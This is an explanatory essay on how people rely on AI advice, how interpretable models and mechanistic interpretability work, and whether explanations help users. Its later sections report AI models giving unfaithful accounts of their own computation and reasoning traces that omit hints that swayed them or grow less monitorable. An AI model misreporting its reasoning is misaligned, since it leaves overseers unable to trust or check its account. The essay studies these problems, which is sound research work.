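Users could look for a system's weaknesses themselves instead of reading about them. In He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), *To Err Is AI!*, 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right eight times out of ten. They judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. For three of the four groups, the middle eight were a debugging exercise in which participants had to say whether the AI's advice was right and correct the highlighted words meant to explain it. They then found out how they had done.

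After the exercise, participants in the debugging groups switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. This rate fell most among people who saw the AI's worst cases first, from 43% to 29%. Accuracy across the debugging groups fell from 67% to 63%.

Some or all of the decline may be due to tiredness, or to participants' growing confidence in their own judgment, rather than to under-reliance caused by seeing too many mistakes. The fourth group saw the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback, and He and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. Participants had also underrated the AI from the start, guessing that it was right on about six reviews in ten.

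The exercise was unlikely to correct that impression, because the AI was wrong on four of the exercise's eight reviews and nobody told participants its overall accuracy. Anyone who took those eight as typical would have concluded that the AI did no better than chance. Yet if participants had accepted all of its advice in the two main rounds, they would have scored 80%, well above the 64% they averaged. Examples of a program's failures need to come with its overall accuracy, such as "the program judged 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and these are some of the 20 it got wrong".

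People also have to know how good they are themselves, and many don't. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 participants logic questions about short passages, with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. The researchers designed a tutorial to show that the advice was fallible and to correct people's opinions of their own ability. It gave participants the correct answers and explained both those answers and the participants' mistakes.

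The tutorial made people's opinions of themselves more accurate, but its effect on reliance was mixed. Participants who had overrated themselves seemed to use the advice more appropriately, while those who had underrated themselves used it significantly worse and gave worse answers. He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned that they were better than they had thought and wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI. Telling people that the AI gets a quarter of such questions wrong could have the same effect on those who get half of them wrong, so it would be safer to give them both error rates.

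Experiments with language models have had similar results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two that Fernandes and colleagues published in 2026, in which people answered questions like those in a law school entrance test. In the first, people with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a baseline, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Koch also describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants became more confident in their own judgment when an AI expressed more confidence, and remained so after the AI was gone. If this happens generally, a confidence figure alters the judgment that the user is supposed to check it against.

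Teaching people how a system works may not make them more careful either. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read a description of its structure understood it better and found it more usable, but they left more grammatical errors in their letters. The description may have made the assistant seem more dependable than it was. A description of its typical grammatical mistakes might have had the opposite effect, but that would have been an explanation of competence.

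### What readers think a language model knows

Language models usually answer in prose without a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this, using GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. For the exam questions, the researchers took the probability that the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. The 301 participants saw the question and the explanation but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

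Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.50 but explains both in the same assured tone, and a reader thinks each has an 80% chance of being right. The reader is much too confident about the second answer. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between how well the model's confidence matches the facts and how well the reader's does the *calibration gap*. The reader also can't tell which answer is more likely to be right, although the model's probabilities distinguish them, and this is the *discrimination gap*. With the models' ordinary explanations, both gaps appeared, and readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

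Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who was used to better answers would have guessed too high even after reading carefully. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

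In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three lengths, each opening with one of three degrees of confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Readers may be treating length as a sign of knowledge. This works fairly well with people, because someone who knows little about a subject usually struggles to write five paragraphs about it, but a language model can do so easily. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's probability, so that low-probability answers sounded unsure.

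The models in the study are now old, and newer ones can often give a better calibrated percentage when asked, as the life-table questions in the last section showed. This doesn't help a reader who never sees the percentage, or who sees it after five confident paragraphs. The study suggests stating the model's uncertainty first and keeping the explanation short. Giving the uncertainty as a number might be even better, since people differ over what "fairly sure" means. However, the gaps concern what readers believed, and readers can have more accurate beliefs about a model without making better decisions with it, as happened with the people who guessed incomes.

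### What to say about a bedside film, and when

A hospital whose software does badly on bedside films could start by making its warning specific. A sentence about woodpeckers kept people from following the AI on woodpeckers, but knowing that it was 90% accurate overall did not. The radiologist must also be able to check whether the warning applies. She can see that a film came from a bedside machine, but she couldn't use a warning about "images unlike the training data" unless the software flagged those images.

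She then needs to be able to check the answer by looking at the film again or ordering another test. The woodpecker warning worked because people could tell the birds apart once they looked, whereas the people guessing incomes had no similar way to check. If radiologists miss even more pneumonias on bedside films than the software does, a warning about the software alone could make matters worse by encouraging them to overrule it.

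Timing probably matters as well. The woodpecker warnings and the income model's confidence figures appeared beside the relevant case. The tutorial and the debugging exercise came beforehand, so people had to remember what they had learned and recognise when it applied. But none of these experiments compared the same warning given in advance and at the moment of decision, so the advantage of the later warning is an inference. A drawback of warning people as they decide is that they start to ignore messages that appear constantly. Cabrera and colleagues recommend reserving descriptions for failures that are common or serious, and showed them on only ten of the 30 items.

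A warning that followed all this advice might appear only on bedside films the software had not flagged, and read: "On bedside films like this one, the software misses 28 of every 100 pneumonias, and our radiologists working alone miss 15. Please check the lower lungs yourself." To include the radiologists' miss rate, the hospital would have to test them as well as the software.

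## How far can internal mechanisms be exposed?

A hospital can warn its radiologists that the software misses pneumonias on bedside films without knowing why. But someone who suspects that the software relies on a metal letter in the X-ray image, or that a lending model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, wants to see how the system works. Developers can build a model simple enough to read. Otherwise, researchers have to reverse-engineer a trained network, which is currently the only option for a chatbot.

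### What makes a model readable?

Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people who call a model transparent may mean quite different properties. The strictest is *simulatability*, the test that Selbst and Barocas borrowed, which requires that a person can take the input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Even this test is ambiguous. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints ($2^{20}$), but any one patient passes through only 20 questions, so a doctor could follow each prediction and never take in the whole model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

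A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation means something by itself. Lipton warns that even the weights of a linear model, which seem to meet this test, depend on what else is in the model, and illustrates this with flu vaccination. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10% of vaccinated old people and 20% of unvaccinated old people catch flu, while the rates for young people are 2% and 4%. The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. But if 80% of the vaccinated and only 20% of the unvaccinated are old, 8.4% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 7.2% of the unvaccinated. A model that leaves out age will then give vaccination a positive weight, and someone reading that weight may conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

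Lipton's last property, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training method. Training a linear model provably leads to a single best solution, but there is no such proof for deep networks. Such a proof reassures an engineer who has to retrain the model every week, but it doesn't help anyone understand the trained model.

No type of model guarantees any of these properties. The spam filter with 10,000 weights is linear, and Lipton thinks that such a model, or a very long list of rules, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. People have none of these properties. We explain our decisions in words, but these explanations are unlikely to describe what our brains did.

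### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that internal mechanisms could nearly always be exposed. One of her examples is a scoring system that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It adds one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for five or more, another for an arrest under a local ordinance, and another for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A score of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest, and a 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk. The system is simple enough for a person to have written by hand, but an algorithm chose the five items and their points from data.

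The judge can see that this score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and can allow for that. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, and many judges may not know. She also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If a typist gets 1% of inputs wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$), compared with about 5% if each form had five inputs.

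The algorithms look for a model that makes few errors and is also short. In the general form that Rudin gives, they minimise

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible models is enormous, so the hard part is finding the best one without trying them all. One algorithm that does this, CORELS, took under a minute to find a list of three rules for data from Broward County in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS.

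Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms run on the same fixed data differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

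A readable model can also help doctors spot mistakes that accuracy tests miss. Lipton mentions a pneumonia model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given patients with asthma lower priority. The mistake would have improved the model's score on accuracy tests using the same records, but a doctor who read "asthma: −1 point" would want to know why.

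The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. COMPAS isn't a complicated learned model. Experts designed it, and Rudin herself says it would apparently be readable if its makers published it. Its predictions were also no better than those of untrained people in Dressel and Farid's study. Matching it with three rules shows that courts gained little by paying for it, but doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses compared with a good neural network. The studies Rudin cites in which several standard learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well are more relevant.

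She concedes that deep learning brought major gains with images, but thinks developers can make image models readable in some ways without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that can find pneumonia in a million-pixel image, let alone one that can answer questions in English. The language models that OpenAI trained in 2025 to have readable circuits come closest, but they are far less capable than the models people use.

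Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This requirement seems more useful than a general debate about accuracy because it would produce a figure for each case. A regulator could then see, for example, whether a bank's neural network judged 2% more borrowers correctly than a scoring system or did no better.

 

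### Why single neurons looked unreadable

To reverse-engineer a trained network, a researcher might start with one neuron, show the network thousands of inputs, and see which make the neuron fire strongly. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things *polysemantic*.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the view that the network's concepts, or *features*, correspond to directions in the space of neuron activity, not to single neurons. Two neurons define a plane, and a plane has room for more than two directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that store five concepts. The five might be dog, apple, heart, boat and eye, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle in that order. The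 network measures how far the activity extends in each concept's direction and counts the concept as present if the reading is above 0.5.

| What is present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Eye | What the network detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | Dog |
| Dog and apple | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | Dog and apple |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | Apple |

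The scheme works when one concept is present, but a dog together with a heart looks like an apple. A network can therefore use superposition only if most of its concepts are absent most of the time. That is a reasonable assumption about text, since few sentences mention both dogs and hearts. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks learn to store features this way. Astral Codex Ten describes one experiment in which a network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

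Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. The neuron becomes more active when a system gets warmer or when two gases mix. A researcher who had never heard of entropy would conclude that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

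### Dictionaries of features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It turns a list of neuron activities $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f_i$, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

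where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises bad rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example above, a heart by itself produces activities of about −0.81 and 0.59 in the two neurons. A good dictionary would turn these two numbers into a list of five, with 1 for heart and 0 for the rest. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features mean. A person, or another AI model, looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

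In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many readable features from a one-layer language model. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and reported the work on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams later made dictionaries of the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Researchers also found that dictionaries trained on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing, could score well on some of the usual measures.

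Bushnaq, in *lucius bushnaq s shortform*, objects to one of those measures. Researchers replace a model's activity with the dictionary's version of it, measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text, and report the share of performance "recovered". If the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when that activity is deleted, and is 2.5 with the dictionary, then the dictionary has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. But reducing the loss from 2.5 to 2.0 is the hardest part of training a language model and may account for most of what makes it useful, so a dictionary that missed half the features could still score 95%.

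Dictionaries also did worse than simpler tools such as the *linear probe*. To build a probe for cats, a researcher averages the model's activity over many texts about cats, then checks how far new activity points in the same direction. *Methodological disaster zone*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, mentions that sparse autoencoders lost even to simple baselines on a test called AxBench. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes did better than its dictionaries at detecting harmful requests, and gave the dictionaries lower priority. By the end of that year the team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to what it called pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a specific safety problem and uses the simplest method that helps. The comparison with probes is a fair test of whether dictionaries are useful yet, but it is a little unfair to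 them in one respect, because a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for.

### How a model added 36 and 59

*Circuit tracing* tries to show how a model gets from one feature to the next, which you can't tell just from knowing which features are active. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute trained to do the same work using readable features, then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. They remove the weak connections, which leaves a graph for a single prompt. To test the graph, they suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, interviewed in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares this kind of work to biology, in which you turn a part off and see whether the animal stops doing what you thought the part was for.

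Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, calculated 36 + 59. It found two parallel paths. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model answered 95. The estimate can be off by as much as four without changing the answer.

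When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found no sign of it when they traced the model's computation. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition separately, by getting sums right. A teacher would have no reason to doubt the description, because it is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and only someone who examined the model's internal computation would know that it is unfaithful.

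This is a good but small result. The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person some hours to analyse. The substitute also leaves out part of what the model does, and that part could contain a second mechanism. This is less worrying for the addition, because when the researchers changed features, the output changed roughly as the graph predicted.

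In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that such work would not add up to an understanding of whole models. They doubted that anyone could explain a terabyte-sized file briefly enough for a person to grasp, and preferred to study broad patterns of activity, as a meteorologist studies weather systems without following each molecule.

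### Were the neurons readable all along?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay saying that he and others had misread the neuron. He argues that polysemantic neurons in early models came mostly from ordinary, fixable problems, not from superposition, and that this one was responding to pointed, V-shaped outlines. Anyone can find something in common between two pictures after the fact, so it matters whether the new description fits other pictures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

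Cammarata's strongest evidence concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no readable neurons. He says that improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. If the network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, that shouldn't have happened, since the model was no larger than before.

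The claims about language models are more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two *poles*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives the unexplained remainder as 2% to 4%. In 2023, he and his then colleagues at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. From a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% of that model's neurons have one main meaning.

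The jump from 1.7% to 70% or 90% attracted most of the excitement, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the figures don't measure the same thing. The results depend heavily on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". He calls this pattern *recursive generalization*: during training, a neuron starts responding to related things, and the later ones can be very different from the first. A strict judge could call the letters "iy" and a phrase about home repairs two unrelated things. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

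The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgments of this kind. One of its tests is whether short descriptions of neurons predict when they will fire. It also reports that few neurons matter at any moment. The model used for this finding activates only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each word or part of a word. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the loss rose by 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a small rise in loss can hide the disappearance of a rare but important ability.

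That figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest. Someone trying to follow one step of the calculation would therefore have more neurons to read in a bigger model, even if each one were perfectly clear.

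Neurons seem to be moderately useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what made them fire, which requires no training or labels, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

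Nanda also worries about completeness. In the Hindustan Times' version, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the addition result shows the same problem. "Around 92" and "ends in 5" are both easy to understand, but you couldn't predict from them that the model would answer 95 unless you knew how it combined them. The unexplained remainder also matters, because 2% of a network with two million poles is 40,000 poles. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail on the inputs they were worried about.

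If the results in Cammarata's essay hold up, researchers are more likely to be able to study a network's original neurons instead of a dictionary that may distort them. The results give much less reason to expect a complete account of what a large model will do.

### A proof that something has to give

Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be perfect, because an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a similar theorem in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They show that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, its explanation can't be both interpretable and completely faithful.

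A theorem needs exact definitions, and most of the interest is in those.

- *Performance.* Given an input $x$, the AI gives each possible output $y$ a probability $Q(y\mid x)$. It performs well if it gives high probability to the right outputs, so that $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ is small on average.
- *Complete faithfulness.* An explanation $e$ is a string of characters. It is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can calculate all of the AI's probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone likes.
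- *Interpretability.* Suzuki and Wang don't define this. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, because people can read and remember only so much.
- *Complexity.* They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $C(y\mid x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them.

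If we measure lengths in bits and let $L$ be the most bits needed for one character of the explanation, the theorem states that for every input and output

$$-\log Q(y\mid x) + L|e| + 2\log(L|e|+1) \ge C(y\mid x) + c$$

where $|e|$ is the number of characters in the explanation and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities. A standard coding method then gives each possible answer with probability $Q$ a code of about $-\log Q$ bits, so likelier answers get shorter codes. The explanation, the code for $y$ and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints $y$ from $x$. This program can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is $C(y\mid x)$. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where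 the explanation ends and the code begins.

Suppose the shortest program for a good answer is 10,000 bits long, and the AI gives this answer a probability of $2^{-2000}$. Encoding the answer using the AI's probabilities takes 2,000 bits, so the explanation has to supply roughly the other 8,000. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,140 characters, or some 200 words.

The minimum of two hundred words is low because no answer is much more complex than its own length, since a program can always contain the answer and print it. For a network that outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the inequality sets almost no minimum length for an explanation of its answer on a single film. Applying the same argument to a million questions at once could give a much higher minimum for an explanation of the whole system, because the program would need the explanation only once while the complexity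 of the answers added up. But this works only if the answers are hard to compress together, and Suzuki and Wang admit there is little hope of calculating how far they can be compressed.

They also quantify a familiar difficulty, which is that a model's parameters are a faithful explanation that nobody can read. A small language model with seven billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night at normal speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the whole model would take 14 years. The theorem doesn't establish how much shorter a faithful explanation could be.

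Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, a limitation that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. A short program could find the best chess move by trying every possible continuation, although it would never finish in practice. Perfect chess is therefore simple by their measure, and "it searches every continuation and picks the best" would be a short and completely faithful explanation of a perfect player. That explanation would teach a human player almost nothing, so a short explanation can be useless even where the theorem allows one.

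The theorem also leaves room for many useful explanations, because it applies only to completely faithful ones. Suzuki and Wang leave for future work the question of how short an explanation could be if it were right 99% of the time. They suggest explaining only the behaviour that matters for a system's use, or accepting a simpler, less accurate system that people can read. Rudin would add that for some decisions the simpler system is no less accurate. Suzuki and Wang also conclude that governments should write their rules on the assumption that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. For large models that is sensible with or without the theorem, given how little of them anyone can explain now. Developers should still answer narrower questions, such as whether the X-ray network's score changes when someone covers up the metal letter.

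## Do explanations of how an answer was reached help the people who receive them?

*Feature attribution*, the usual way to explain one decision by a model that nobody can read, uses the same idea as covering up the metal letter and watching the score. It gives each part of the input, such as a patch of an image, a word or an applicant's income, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. (The "features" here are parts of the input, not of the network's internal activity.) Language models supply a different kind of explanation, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Either kind can be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer, and even a faithful explanation may not tell a radiologist or a loan officer whether the answer is right.

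### Dividing the credit for a score

Suppose the X-ray network gives a score of 0.9 to a film that shows a whitish patch in the lung and a metal letter in the corner. A developer covers up one, then the other, then both, and gets these scores (all invented):

| What the network can see | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither patch nor letter | 0.2 |
| Patch only | 0.5 |
| Letter only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

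Together the patch and the letter raise the score by 0.7. How much of that is due to the patch depends on when we uncover it. If it comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, or by 0.3. If the letter is already visible, it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9, or by 0.5. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, which was to average each player's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Applied to the film, his method gives

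$$\text{patch} = \tfrac12(0.3+0.5)=0.4 \qquad\qquad \text{letter}=\tfrac12(0.2+0.4)=0.3$$

and the two credits add up to 0.7. With $n$ features, the credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are visible, and the sum covers every set that leaves out $i$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

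These numbers would help a radiologist see that something is wrong with the software, since a metal letter gets a credit of 0.3. But she couldn't tell from them whether this patient has pneumonia, or even what would happen to the score without the letter. Covering the letter lowers the score by 0.4, not 0.3, because the patch and the letter together add 0.2 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Shapley's method splits that extra equally between them, but covering the letter removes all of it.

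A second network might give scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in the same four situations. Its patch and letter don't reinforce each other, yet their credits are again 0.4 and 0.3. If the hospital flags every film that scores above 0.45, covering the patch would remove the first network's flag but not the second's. Anyone who wants to know what would have changed the outcome therefore needs a counterfactual explanation instead.

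An attribution can also be unfaithful. One reason is that a developer can't remove part of an image without putting something in its place, and a network that has never seen an image with a grey square on it may react to the square. Data in tables has the same problem. If a program changes a loan applicant's age from 58 to 20 but leaves her 30 years of employment as they are, the model is assessing someone who couldn't exist, so its output is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

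The other reason is that the full calculation soon becomes too long. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values, usually estimates them. Another tool, LIME, tries many altered versions of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. If we fit the best straight-line formula to the four scores in the table, we get

$$0.15 + 0.4\times\text{patch} + 0.3\times\text{letter}$$

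where each feature counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it isn't. This predicts 0.15, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.85, so it is wrong by 0.05 every time. (LIME also gives more weight to versions close to the original, which this calculation leaves out.) An error of 0.05 is harmless, but it comes from a toy with two features, and a straight line could be much further out for a network that responds to hundreds of parts of an image in combination. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that LIME and SHAP are by definition approximations of how a model reasons.

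### The reasoning a language model writes out

Many language models now write a long passage of reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's unfaithful account of adding 36 and 59 could not have influenced its answer, because the model gave the account afterwards, when asked.

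In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful passages were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

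These figures don't mean that written reasoning in general leaves out three-quarters of what matters, because a hint gives the answer away and a model can use it without writing anything down. It would be harder to leave out the intermediate results of a long calculation that the model can't do in one step. But many of the influences that critics worry about are more like the hint. A model that assesses loan applications could take an applicant's name into account without mentioning it.

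A reader can learn more from what a model's reasoning mentions than from what it omits. Suppose an improper hint influences 20 in every 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those cases. The reader catches five. Of the 95 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint, 15 still depended on it. So when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reader's estimate of the chance that it influenced the answer drops only from 20% to about 16%.

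Both models that Chen and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily easier to check this way. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that someone looking for misbehaviour can learn less from it.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

An explanation that shows people the model itself can't be unfaithful to it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The first had 1,250 participants and used apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had a model, which used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. For each version, one group saw the model's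 weights and another saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. All the participants saw the same eight facts, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions on nearly all the apartments, so those four groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-fact model when its weights were hidden. On typical apartments, they would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

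The researchers made up the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who had a model tended to overestimate the price compared with people who had none, and those who could see the model's weights corrected it *less* than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had the same result. In both experiments, people who could see the weights also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced too.

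This is odd, because the weights showed exactly where the mistake came from. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the strange layout because they were focused on the numbers. Their later experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before they had heard of the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the first two experiments. When participants saw an on-screen note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

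The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the model, but the result is still a problem for one of Rudin's arguments for readable models. She expects a judge who can see that a score leaves out the seriousness of the crime to allow for that. Participants who could see that the model's price depended only on bathrooms and floor area could likewise have allowed for what it left out, but on the whole they didn't. Her argument about finding mistakes in a model before anyone uses it is less affected. A doctor who reads through a list of weights and stops at "asthma: −1 point" is examining the model, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

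### More persuasive, right or wrong

If an AI is much better than its users, an explanation can improve their decisions just by making them accept its answers more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. In the study, 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly. Participants earned bonuses for judging more than 90% or 95% correctly, so they couldn't earn one by copying the AI.

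All the participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words that LIME had picked out, or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the law questions, it was a short written argument.

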